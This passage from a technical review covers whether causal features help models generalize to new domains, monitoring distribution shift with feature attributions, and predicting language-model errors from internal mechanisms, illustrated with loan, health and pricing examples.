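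For diabetes, the domains were racial groups. The causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change what they eat and insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and strokes were anti-causal, since diabetes makes them more likely. Having health insurance was also anti-causal, because the cost of treatment encourages people to get it.

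They trained 42,000 models of many kinds, including decision-tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for new domains. On all 16 tasks, the best models using every feature were at least as accurate as the best causal predictors, in both the original domain and the new one, allowing for statistical error. Models using the larger set of arguably causal features also did at least as well on every task as those using only the strictly causal ones. On seven tasks, the causal predictors did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

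Nastl and Hardt also didn't find that causal predictors made up for their lower accuracy with greater stability. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less for models that used all features than for the causal predictors. A causal predictor had the smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, where it predicted the most common outcome for everyone, which can keep accuracy stable without making the predictions useful.

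Five tasks had anti-causal features, and on all five, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. This was surprising because a model using anti-causal features alone did no better than a constant guess in the original domain, and on two of the tasks it was extremely inaccurate in the new one.

One possible reason is that accuracy measures only whether yes-or-no guesses are right. If 13% of people have diabetes and high blood pressure doubles the risk, the best guess for someone with high blood pressure is still that they don't have diabetes. If that person is also obese and has a poor diet, high blood pressure might push the risk above one half and change the guess. This can't be the whole explanation of the study's results, because the main findings also held for balanced accuracy, which gives the group with the condition and the group without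 it equal weight.

An attribution might correctly show an auditor that a diabetes model relies on cholesterol, which is an effect of the disease. The evidence from these tasks suggests that removing cholesterol and the other effects would not help the model in a new population.

### Letting an algorithm find the causes

Nastl and Hardt may have sorted some features wrongly, so they checked whether this affected their conclusions. On all but one task, removing any single feature from the causal set never produced a model that did better in the new domain than the model using all the features. They also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and a subset did significantly better than the full set only on that same task.

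The exception involved predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All the subsets that beat the full set left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't favour causal predictors.

Some training methods are designed to find stable relationships automatically. Invariant risk minimisation transforms the inputs so that the same classifier is best in every training domain. Risk extrapolation penalises a model whose loss varies between training domains. On the eight tasks with enough domains to use them, neither these two methods nor three related ones improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

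Algorithms that try to infer causes from data usually found none. Invariant causal prediction looks for sets of features whose relationship to the outcome is the same in every training domain, then keeps only the features that all those sets share. It returned a cause on one of six tasks. The PC algorithm returned causes on four of 14, and some were wrong. For example, it listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though weeks worked is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

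Having too few training domains may be part of the problem. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, point out that a few training domains aren't enough to verify the conditions that would guarantee success in a new one. For example, a relationship that is the same in three cities may change in a fourth.

Earlier work on images had also given reason for caution. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods meant to stay accurate in new domains, testing them on seven datasets under the same conditions. Carefully implemented ordinary training on the pooled data matched the best results from the specialised methods.

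### A repeat with different models

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reused Nastl and Hardt's feature sets on a selection of the same kinds of task. Their average accuracies in new domains, in percent, were:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| group robust training | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
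| invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The strictly causal features performed worst with every method. With XGBoost, accuracy also fell more between old and new domains when the model used these features (11.3 percentage points) than when it used all features (8.2). But the arguably causal features beat the full set with three of the five methods, so the results are stronger evidence against using only the surest causes than for using every feature. Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings of each method instead of tuning it, which may have hurt some methods more than others, whereas Nastl and Hardt compared the best tuned models.

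*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a similar finding from a hospital study. A model that used only direct causes was trained on patients aged 75 or under and remained accurate when tested on older ones. A version that used all the variables did even better.

### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski and colleagues argue that Nastl and Hardt's results don't count against the theory, because the features Nastl and Hardt labeled causal didn't behave as the theory requires. A complete set of causes should have no concept shift, which is a change between domains in how the outcome relates to the inputs. Machlanski and colleagues looked at the three datasets with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model, using concept shift measurements from Nastl and Hardt's appendix. Several of the largest shifts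 involved features labeled causal, including place of birth and race in the income data, and age and difficulty seeing in the public health insurance data. Many of the non-causal features had little or no concept shift.

The two-input example shows why this matters. Suppose the relationship between income and repayment changes instead, so that

outcome = t × X + R + noise,

with t equal to 1 at home. The model with both inputs now has an error of (t − 1)² + 1, and the causal one has an error of (t − 1)² + 2. Both lose the same amount of accuracy when t changes, and the causal predictor is worse in every city. It has given up a stable clue and kept the unstable one.

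Machlanski and colleagues suggest that the "causes" may have been unstable because Nastl and Hardt labelled some features wrongly, or because the datasets lack other causes that vary between domains. They also criticise the study for not checking that each feature was stable before using it. But checking this in the new domain requires outcomes from there, which a lender entering a new city doesn't have. And researchers who kept only features that had proved stable would no longer be testing whether causes are stable.

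The missing causes are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the theory. Suppose repayment depends on how much money borrowers have left after paying rent, which the form doesn't ask about. Salary is then a genuine cause of repayment, but the same salary goes less far in an expensive city. With annual figures in thousands of dollars:

| | Average salary | Average rent | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
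| city A | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| city B | 60 | 35 | 25 |

Within each city, borrowers who earn more have more left over if their rent is the same. But borrowers in the city with higher salaries have less left over, so a model trained on salaries from both cities may predict that people with higher salaries are less likely to repay. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

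Reddy and colleagues think such hidden causes explain Nastl and Hardt's findings. They simulated data with the same reversal, and ordinary regression on the one observed cause learned the wrong direction. Invariant risk minimisation and two other methods designed for new domains made similar mistakes. The regression learned the right direction once it was also given summaries of each domain, comparable to a city's average salary. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden cause improved its predictions further. For the lender, this feature could be the local bus fare, which doesn't cause anyone to repay a loan but may indicate how high the rent is.

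This is a good explanation of how a non-causal feature can help in a new place, but the evidence that it accounts for the real results is indirect. Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of change between domains in eight real datasets and found all four in each, as they would expect if hidden causes varied. The same changes could also arise if the process that produces the outcome differed between domains. As they note, American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. Two identical households could get different decisions in different states, and a model could not predict the difference from facts about the households alone.

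The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt grant that their causal features only approximate the true causes, that hidden variables may confound them, and that causal methods may do better on other data. They name two medical problems where earlier research found such methods promising, one of which is predicting deaths in a hospital after it changes its computer system. Machlanski and colleagues accept that datasets rarely contain every cause of the outcome, that a non-causal correlation can be stable across all the domains in a study, and that ignoring symptoms can waste useful information. They also say causal theory can't be reduced to a rule for choosing features. So neither side recommends training only on known causes as a general policy.

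### Do the tests contain dangerous changes?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the benchmarks can't show the benefit of avoiding unreliable correlations, because those correlations never change enough to do harm. They point to a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate where they were trained are also more accurate elsewhere. In the two-input example, this happens whenever s stays above one half, because the model with both inputs is then more accurate both before and after the move.

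Some tests do include harmful changes, and ordinary models can fail them badly. One uses handwritten digits coloured so that the colour goes with the correct label in two domains and against it in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods remained accurate in the first two domains and did poorly in the third. When the training data included another domain with the reversed colours, the worst results came much closer to the typical ones. The methods had relied on colour because doing so had not reduced their accuracy on the original training data.

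Salaudeen and colleagues are right that a benchmark without harmful changes is a poor test of whether a training method avoids unreliable correlations. But a benchmark chosen because it contains harmful changes will almost inevitably favour methods that avoid those correlations, and it can't show how often a lender or hospital will face such a change. Nastl and Hardt's tasks are more informative about how often that happens, although they come mostly from American surveys and hospitals.

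Averages can also hide harmful changes within a dataset. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of cases where models that were more accurate in the original domain were less accurate in the new one. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the test set. Because they selected groups that showed this pattern, their results can't establish how common the problem would be in a new place chosen in advance. But the results do show that a model can have good average accuracy in a new city and still do worse for many of its residents because it learned the old city so well.

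Artificial digits have known causes but are unlike most practical problems, while real loan records come from a practical problem whose causes are not known. As a middle ground, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled devices for *The Causal Chambers*, containing real physical systems whose causal structure they know and have tested. Researchers can change one variable at a time and see which models still predict well, without arguing about which features are causes.

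### Where causal constraints helped

Causal constraints have helped most clearly when someone deliberately broke the correlations that a model might otherwise use. In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, Pichler and Hartig (2023) simulated an observational study of lung cancer and trained models to predict the disease from smoking and diet, with or without lung volume. The models with lung volume were more accurate on new cases from the same study. But lung volume was a shared effect of other variables, and including it distorted the estimated effect of smoking. In a simulated randomised trial, which removed some of the old correlations, the models without lung volume were more accurate.

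The minimax result covers this kind of change, and researchers can guarantee in a simulation that nothing else changes. They can't guarantee that in hospitals or cities, so the result is better evidence for using causal predictors to forecast the effects of an intervention than for using them whenever a model is applied somewhere new.

Some methods have helped on real data by using causal ideas less strictly. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that combines existing inputs into new ones, guided by an estimated causal graph. In artificial tests that left the causal mechanisms unchanged, its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based systems. It also kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three moves, one rival's engineered inputs did worse than the raw data. These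 results don't contradict Nastl and Hardt, because the causal graph guided the system's choices without excluding non-causal features.

Londschien and colleagues ran a larger test, on about 400,000 intensive-care patients in nine databases from three continents. They used anchor regression, which keeps all the features and chooses its weights to minimise the sum, over all the hospital databases, of

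Σ (error)² + (γ − 1) × n × (average error)²,

where n is the number of observations in a database. When γ is 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ adds a penalty if the model's predictions are too high on average in one database and too low in another, so it discourages the model from relying on relationships that vary between hospitals.

They also developed a version for decision trees and used it to forecast creatinine, a measure of kidney function, a day ahead. The penalty reduced the squared error by around 1% in four databases not used in training, and by around 3% in a Chinese children's hospital. For some databases and models, the gain was about as large as that from doubling the number of local patients available for training. The improvements were usually largest where the patients were least like those in the training data, as the theory predicts.

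Two details weaken this success as evidence for causal theory. First, the penalty still helped when Londschien and colleagues defined the groups by diagnosis codes, even though doing so violates one of the method's causal assumptions. Second, γ was hard to choose in advance. The usual procedure, which leaves out one training database at a time, tended to select values between 1 and 4, which were too low for the most unusual hospitals. Someone who doesn't know how different a new hospital is may therefore miss part of the gain.

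### Keeping the symptoms that don't change

Causal theory also supports keeping some features that aren't causes of the outcome. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model for predicting skin cancer has to move between populations with different skin tones. One symptom may look different in the new population, while the disease produces another in the same way in both. The second symptom is an effect of cancer, but dropping it would make the model less accurate for no benefit.

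If there are no hidden common causes, and the process behind the outcome itself doesn't change, the best stable set of inputs contains every feature except

- effects of the outcome that arise differently in the new place, and
- anything that those effects influence.

Training only on causes is a cautious choice for someone who doesn't know which effects will change, but it discards the information in the effects. Kostin and colleagues give this loss as one reason ordinary training often beats stable predictors on realistic data. The other is that the available domains usually don't reveal which features are stable.

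A few labelled cases from the new place can help in choosing between models. Kostin and colleagues study this choice when each candidate model is trained on a different set of features. If Δ is the difference in expected squared error between the best candidate and the next best, the number of new cases needed to benefit reliably from the best one grows in proportion to 1/Δ. They prove this for linear models, assuming plenty of data from the old place, and show that no method can do fundamentally better.

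In the two-input example, Δ is the absolute value of 2s − 1. If the correlation reverses completely, so that s = −1, Δ is 3 and the lender should soon see which model is better. If s is 0.4, Δ is only 0.2, and by this scaling the lender would need 15 times as many completed loans to tell, but would also lose much less by choosing wrongly. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the change is large, because it supplies a good candidate model that the lender can identify from a few local cases.

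Whether a model stays accurate in a new place can also matter less when local data is available. For the Chinese children's hospital, Londschien and colleagues found that a model trained on fewer than 100 of the hospital's own patients could match one trained on the large outside databases. But creatinine results arrive within a day, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether its first borrowers in a new city have repaid.

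## Can an explanation forecast where a model will be wrong?

While a lender waits for repayments from a new city, it can explain every score. If the explanations showed that the model was going wrong, the lender could stop making loans before it lost much money. Whether they can show this depends on what is different about the new city.

### A change that attributions cannot show

The model discussed earlier, X + R, scores people on income plus distance from the city centre. In a city where the link between distance and repayment is reversed, its average squared error rises from 1 to 5. If incomes and distances there follow the same pattern as at home, so do the scores, and an applicant with a given income and distance gets the same attributions in both cities. The outcome doesn't appear in the formulas for interventional, observational or causal attributions, so a change in how the outcome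 relates to the inputs can't affect these attributions.

A list of repayments might not reveal the problem either. The outcome is X + R + noise at home and X − R + noise in the new city. If R is symmetric around zero, the two sums have the same distribution. The lender would have to match each repayment to the borrower's form to detect the change.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), a doctoral thesis, gives a similar example in which two inputs swap their effects on the outcome. Someone who has the new outcomes can fit a second model to them and compare its attributions with the first model's. In a simulation, this comparison revealed the swap even though the inputs, outcomes and scores all had the same distributions as before. Attributions can therefore help describe a concept shift, but only once the outcomes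 are known, and by then the lender could measure the first model's accuracy directly.

### A monitor built from attributions

Attributions are more useful for detecting changes in the inputs. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed a monitor that works without any new outcomes:

1. Train the model on old cases, keeping some of them aside.
2. Compute attributions for the old cases kept aside and for the new cases.
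3. Train a second model, the detector, to tell from a case's attributions whether it is old or new.
4. Test the detector on cases it hasn't seen.

The measure of success is AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen new case as more likely to be new than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the detector is linear, its weights also show which inputs' attributions have changed.

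The usual alternatives to monitoring attributions are to monitor the inputs or the scores. Monitoring inputs can cause false alarms when the model ignores the input that changed, and monitoring scores can miss changes that cancel out. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two inputs, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the inputs swap ranges, the attributions change but the distribution of scores doesn't.

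In the thesis version of this example, the outcome is still the sum of the two inputs, so the model's accuracy does not change. The monitor raises an alarm anyway, and it raises none when the link between distance and repayment reverses. The method detects a change in what drives the scores, which may or may not be a problem. Both works state that it cannot predict a loss of accuracy.

The attribution monitor's advantage over simpler monitors was small in some tests. In one simulation, Mougan Navarro gradually increased the correlation between two inputs and checked how closely each monitor's reading followed it. The attribution monitor's reading had a correlation of 0.99 with the true change, compared with 0.97 for a measure of the change in scores and 0.18 for a detector trained on the raw inputs. The test put the raw inputs at a disadvantage because the detector was a logistic regression,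 which mainly picks up differences in averages, and the averages hadn't changed.

Mougan Navarro ran further tests on US census records. In one, the model learned from data on one ethnic group, and the new data contained a growing share of people from another. The attribution monitor's reading had a correlation of 0.98 with that share, and a standard statistical test on the raw inputs reached 0.99. But tests on the raw inputs do not depend on the model. When Mougan Navarro varied the model instead of the data, the new group had little effect on the attributions of decision trees with only one or two levels of questions, and a larger effect on those of more complex models.

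Another test used a model trained on Californian records from 2014 and new data from every state in 2018. For predicting income, California in 2018 looked most like the old data and Puerto Rico the least, mainly because of differences in the attributions for place of birth. For predicting whether people had moved house in the past year, every state's AUC was below 0.70 except Puerto Rico's. The results for commuting time are less clear, since the most unusual place is Puerto Rico in the 2023 paper but Kansas in the thesis. These figures show where the model was responding to a different mix of inputs, but they don't measure whether it made more mistakes there.

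The thesis also compares interventional with observational attributions, using a related tool that predicts from a person's attributions which of two racial groups they belong to. On four census tasks, the choice of attribution method changed the tool's AUC by at most about a millionth. Mougan Navarro concludes that the differences between the two methods largely disappear when comparing populations instead of individuals.

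That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the test covered one pair of groups and both the model and the detector were linear. If a linear model gives some weight to every input, both kinds of attribution are usually different combinations of the same inputs, and a linear detector can extract the same information from either.

The choice between interventional and observational attributions can matter when the model ignores an input. Suppose a lender scores people on income and ignores a neighbourhood rating whose correlation with income is 0.8. If every neighbourhood's rating then rises by one standard deviation, the applicants' scores and interventional attributions don't change. But if the lender computes observational attributions using the old correlation, it would get an alarm about an input its model doesn't use, because the neighbourhood's attribution would rise by 0.4 for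 everyone and income's would fall by 0.4.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Other methods estimate the accuracy itself. The simplest is importance weighting, which gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. If high earners are half as common in the new city, each high earner in the old records counts half as much towards the estimate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that importance weighting, like most methods for estimating performance, assumes that the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has not changed.

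*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates a model's accuracy on new cases from its confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Suppose a model gets 80% of the old cases right. The method finds the confidence level that 80% of the old cases exceed, say 0.7. If 65% of the new cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 65%. On a range of image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

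This method works even if a confidence of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right. This helps because *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many methods for making confidence match accuracy fail when the data change. But the threshold that gave the right answer for the old data must also give it for the new data, and it would not do so in the city where distance has the opposite effect.

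A third approach compares several models with one another. It relies on accuracy on the line, the link between models' accuracy on old and new data, which is often close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Finding a and b normally requires the new outcomes. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered that the share of cases on which two networks give the same answer follows almost the same line, and anyone can compute that share without knowing the right answers.

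For photographs with artificial fog, for example, the line for agreement had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network that classifies 95% of clear photographs correctly has an old value of 1.645. Its predicted new value is therefore 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, or about 88% accuracy. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 87%.

Across the datasets where the pattern held, the average error was 2% or less. It didn't hold for images of cancer tissue or photographs from wildlife cameras, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a tight line. The lack of a tight line for agreement would have warned users. The two lines matched only for neural networks, so the method is less useful to lenders, whose models are often decision trees.

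The warning sign is based on an observed pattern, so it can fail. If several networks all learned to predict X + R at home, they would agree just as often in the city where distance has the opposite effect. The method would then predict no loss of accuracy, and nothing would look unusual.

It can also be hard to tell when an assumption matters. An earlier theory of why agreement predicts accuracy assumed that the networks' confidence matches their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested agreement on two datasets that violated this assumption. The violation was much worse on one of them, RxRx1, yet the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy was higher there (0.979 versus 0.926).

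*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for taking all their evidence from the model being evaluated, whose outputs may be biased in new conditions. Its method adds evidence from a second, general-purpose model. This should help to the extent that the second model has learned something about the new conditions that the first has not.

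### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work for every kind of change. A loan example based loosely on theirs shows why. A model predicts that high earners will repay and low earners will default. The lender has records for 200 borrowers at home, and a new city has 50 high earners and 150 low earners.

| | High earners: repay / default | Low earners: repay / default | Accuracy |
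|---|---|---|---|
| home | 90 / 10 | 30 / 70 | 80% |
| new city, if each income group repays at the old rate | 45 / 5 | 45 / 105 | 75% |
| new city, if repayers and defaulters earn what they did at home | 30 / 20 | 10 / 140 | 85% |

In the second row, the city has fewer high earners, but salary has the same relationship to repayment as at home. In the third, the share of people who repay has fallen, but 75% of those who repay are still high earners, as are 12.5% of those who default. The forms, scores and attributions are identical in the two cases, so a method that uses only these and correctly estimates 75% accuracy in one case must be wrong in the other. Such a method can't show whether accuracy has gone up or down.

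Garg and colleagues show that an arbitrary model's accuracy in a new place can be determined only if the assumptions allow just one possible relationship between inputs and outcome there. Causal knowledge can sometimes supply such an assumption. For example, during an epidemic a disease becomes more common but still produces the same symptoms, which is the kind of change in the third row. An explanation of how the model computes its score doesn't contain this knowledge, because it describes the model rather than the disease and its symptoms.

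### Looking inside a language model

An explanation of a model has a better chance of predicting its errors when the right answer still depends on the same things as before but the model may work it out differently. For example, typos in a question don't change whether $5 is between $2 and $8, but they may cause a language model that otherwise answers correctly to get it wrong. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such errors from the model's internal calculations.

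A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. Suppose a model is asked whether a price falls between two limits, and a researcher suspects that some part of these numbers records whether the price is below the upper limit. To test this, the researcher runs one prompt asking whether $5 is between $2 and $8, and another asking whether $12 is between $3 and $9. The researcher then copies the suspected part from the second run into the first and lets the model finish. If the suspicion is right, the model should now answer no to the first question, as though $5 were above the $8 limit.

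This is an interchange intervention. The suspected part need not be a particular set of numbers in the list. It can be a set of directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers. If Q contains these directions, the altered state is

(I − QᵀQ) × first state + QᵀQ × second state,

where I leaves a state unchanged and QᵀQ keeps only the part of it that lies along the directions. An algorithm called distributed alignment search adjusts Q until the swaps have the expected effect as often as possible. The share of swaps that do is the interchange intervention accuracy.

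Huang and colleagues use the resulting variables to predict errors in two ways. The first, counterfactual simulation, requires a collection of prompts that the model has already answered correctly. Suppose someone asks which country Osaka is in, using a new kind of prompt, and the model answers Japan. The researchers copy the part that normally records the country from this run into runs on the earlier prompts about other cities. If those runs now produce the answer Japan, the model probably worked out the new answer in its usual way, and the method predicts that it is correct. If they produce something else, the answer is more likely to be wrong. In symbols, the method estimates

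P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B),

where Y is the answer, V the copied variable and B everything else in the model's state. Nobody has to know which country Osaka is in.

The second method, value probing, trains a simple linear classifier to read the variable's value from the model's internal state, again using prompts that the model answered correctly. If the classifier can't confidently assign any value to the variable on a new prompt, the method predicts an error. Value probing takes less compute than counterfactual simulation, which has to run the model again for every copy.

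### Ten changes to the prompt

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They chose five tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the mechanism, and changes that made the model less accurate without changing the task:

| Task | Changes to the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| say whether a price is between two limits | another currency; typos | 96% | 91%; 80% |
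| pick out the name that isn't repeated | Chinese names; rewording | 98% | 83%; 71% |
| name a city's country | another language; different examples | 90% | 86%; 78% |
| answer multiple-choice exam questions | new option labels; a distracting option | 65% | 60%; 55% |
| withhold knowledge of Harry Potter | longer passages; rewording | 97% | 96%; 92% |

For each setting, they assembled equal numbers of right and wrong answers and used AUC to measure how well each method told them apart, where 0.5 again means guessing. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. With Chinese names, its AUC was 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best confidence score. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

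Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, using any sign of error in the model's state at the end of the prompt. On the price task, the probe had an AUC of 0.955 with the original wording but only 0.627 with another currency. Counterfactual simulation did slightly worse with the original wording, at 0.907, but its AUC fell only to 0.856 with the other currency. The probe had learned a sign that correlated with errors under the original conditions, much as the loan model had learned that distance correlated with repayment.

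Causal methods did better here than in Nastl and Hardt's study, where causal predictors did worse than ordinary models in new places. One likely reason is that nobody has a complete list of what causes people to repay loans or develop diabetes, whereas comparing a price with two limits requires only two facts. The results here were also weaker for tasks whose mechanisms are less well understood.

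### Where confidence did as well

On the original exam questions, confidence had an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.785 for counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions range from algebra to international law and share only the multiple-choice format. The variable they located records the position of the chosen option, so it can show that the model was selecting option C, but not whether the algebra that led to C was sound. When they added a distracting option that read "The correct answer is A", counterfactual simulation did better than confidence, 0.810 to 0.770.

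The model's confidence in its answer words also did well on the Harry Potter task with longer passages, with an AUC of 0.931 against 0.860 for a version of counterfactual simulation. The longer passages were the mildest change in the study, lowering accuracy from 97% to 96%.

A further experiment with the city task suggests that the size of the change matters. The prompt gave two examples of cities in the same country and then asked about a city somewhere else. Huang and colleagues varied the country in the examples:

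| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | AUC of best confidence score | AUC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

When the examples barely affected the model's accuracy, checking the mechanism was no better than looking at the confidence score, which takes much less work. The mechanism became worth checking when the model was making many more mistakes than usual. Someone who has no correct answers to compare with may not know whether that is happening.

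Most of the evidence comes from this one small model. Huang and colleagues also tried the city task in its original form on a 13-billion-parameter model, where counterfactual simulation reached 0.877 and the best confidence score reached 0.649. For a 70-billion-parameter model they measured only confidence, which reached 0.898, because simulation would have taken too much computation. Today's leading models are far more capable than any of these, and they do many tasks for which nobody has worked out the mechanism.

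### Causes that don't predict errors

An internal variable can strongly affect a model's answer but poorly predict whether that answer is right. Variables that scored higher in interchange interventions generally predicted correctness better. But Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer representations predicted correctness poorly despite having strong causal effects. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its answer is right.

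On the price task, for example, the model has to represent the price before comparing it with anything. Changing the represented price from $5 to $12 would change many answers, so the represented price is clearly a cause. But if the model always represents the price correctly and makes its mistakes in the comparison, this variable will look the same before right and wrong answers. To predict errors, a variable must affect the answer and sometimes be computed incorrectly. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that when two candidate locations for a variable do equally well in interventions, researchers might prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

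In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed that locating a fact in a language model gave no useful guidance about which layer's weights were best to edit to make the model give a different answer. Earlier researchers had located facts by adding noise to the input, restoring one internal state at a time and seeing which restorations brought back the right answer. They had then used the results to choose which layer to edit. For one of several other kinds of edit, the fact's location was somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

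The original experiments may still be right about what restoring a state does, but knowing the effect of one intervention may not be enough to predict the effect of another. For example, a bank could trace a bad score to a mistake in the income field and still fix the score by adding a correction at the last step of the formula.

A simplified version of a model can also give a wrong forecast of where the original will fail. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network that language models use, on tasks such as matching brackets and completing computer code. They then simplified the networks' internal states, for example by keeping only the directions in which the states varied most. The simplified versions imitated the originals well on familiar kinds of data but less well on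 unfamiliar ones, where each version sometimes handled the data correctly when the other didn't.

Ewald and colleagues' linear model shows how this can happen. It included the terms 0.36 × X1 − 0.36 × X2, which nearly cancelled because X1 and X2 were almost equal in the original data. Someone simplifying the formula could delete both terms and hardly change any prediction on that data. But in a new place where X1 and X2 differed by 10, the predictions of the original and simplified models would differ by 3.6.

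Counterfactual simulation also relies on a simplified account of the model, but it checks whether that account holds for each new prompt and treats a failure as a sign that the answer may be wrong. This makes it less vulnerable to the problem that Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues describe, provided the model's usual mechanism is still the right one for the task. If a shop listed an item at 9 pounds and a customer asked whether it cost between 8 and 10 dollars, a language model could compare the numbers in its usual way without converting the currency, pass the check, and still be wrong.

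## What happens when people act on the explanation?

Applicants may read the lender's explanation and change something before they apply again. An applicant can change an entry on the form, the real-world feature behind it, or her ability to repay, and these changes can affect her score quite differently. When many people act on the same explanation, they can also make an accurate model inaccurate.

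### The form, the salary and the ability to repay

Suppose that

Y = I + U

R = Y + V,

where Y is an applicant's ability to repay, I is her income and R is her credit record. U covers everything else that helps her repay, such as low household costs, and V covers luck and mistakes in the record. I, U and V are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The lender sees only I and R. The difference between them is U + V, and because U and V vary equally, the best guess is that U accounts for half of it. The best score is therefore

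score = I + ½ × (R − I) = ½I + ½R.

Its error is half the difference between U and V, so the average squared error is 0.50.

| What the applicant does | Change in score | Change in ability to repay |
|---|---|---|
| overstates her income by 1 | +½ | 0 |
| inflates her record by 1 | +½ | 0 |
| really earns 1 more | +1 | +1 |
| cuts her household costs by 1 | +½ | +1 |

A real raise counts twice because her record eventually improves too. Cutting costs helps her repay just as much as a raise, but it counts once because the lender sees it only through her record. The interventional attributions, ½I and ½R, are correct for the first two rows. Used as advice about her salary, however, they understate the effect of a raise by half, and they make inflating the record look as good as earning more.

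If every applicant inflates her record by 1, perhaps by opening dummy card accounts, every score rises by ½, but nobody becomes better able to repay. The squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.50 + ½² = 0.75. The formula has not changed, so the attributions still describe it correctly.

### A discount that seems to drive customers away

In the loan example, the attributions at least had the right sign. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the documentation of the SHAP software, gives an example where they don't. The example uses XGBoost to predict which of 10,000 simulated subscribers to a product will renew. According to the attributions, customers with larger discounts were less likely to renew, and customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, a discount makes renewal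 slightly more likely, reporting a bug has no effect, and running into a bug makes renewal slightly less likely.

The cause is a variable that the model never sees, namely how much a customer needs the product. Sales staff give big discounts to people who seem uninterested, and those people often leave anyway. Such a common cause of an input and the outcome is a confounder. Some invented figures show how it can reverse a sign:

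| | Small discount | Large discount |
|---|---|---|
| customers with a strong need | 72 of 80 renew (90%) | 19 of 20 renew (95%) |
| customers with a weak need | 8 of 20 renew (40%) | 36 of 80 renew (45%) |
| all customers | 80 of 100 renew (80%) | 55 of 100 renew (55%) |

A large discount raises the renewal rate by 5 points in each group. But a model given only the discount predicts a renewal rate of 80% for a small discount and 55% for a large one, so a large discount has an attribution of −12.5 points relative to the average of 67.5%. These predictions are fine for estimating next year's revenue, provided the sales staff don't change how they give discounts. If a manager acted on the attribution and gave everyone a small discount, the model would forecast a renewal rate of 80%, but the actual rate would fall from 67.5% to 65%.

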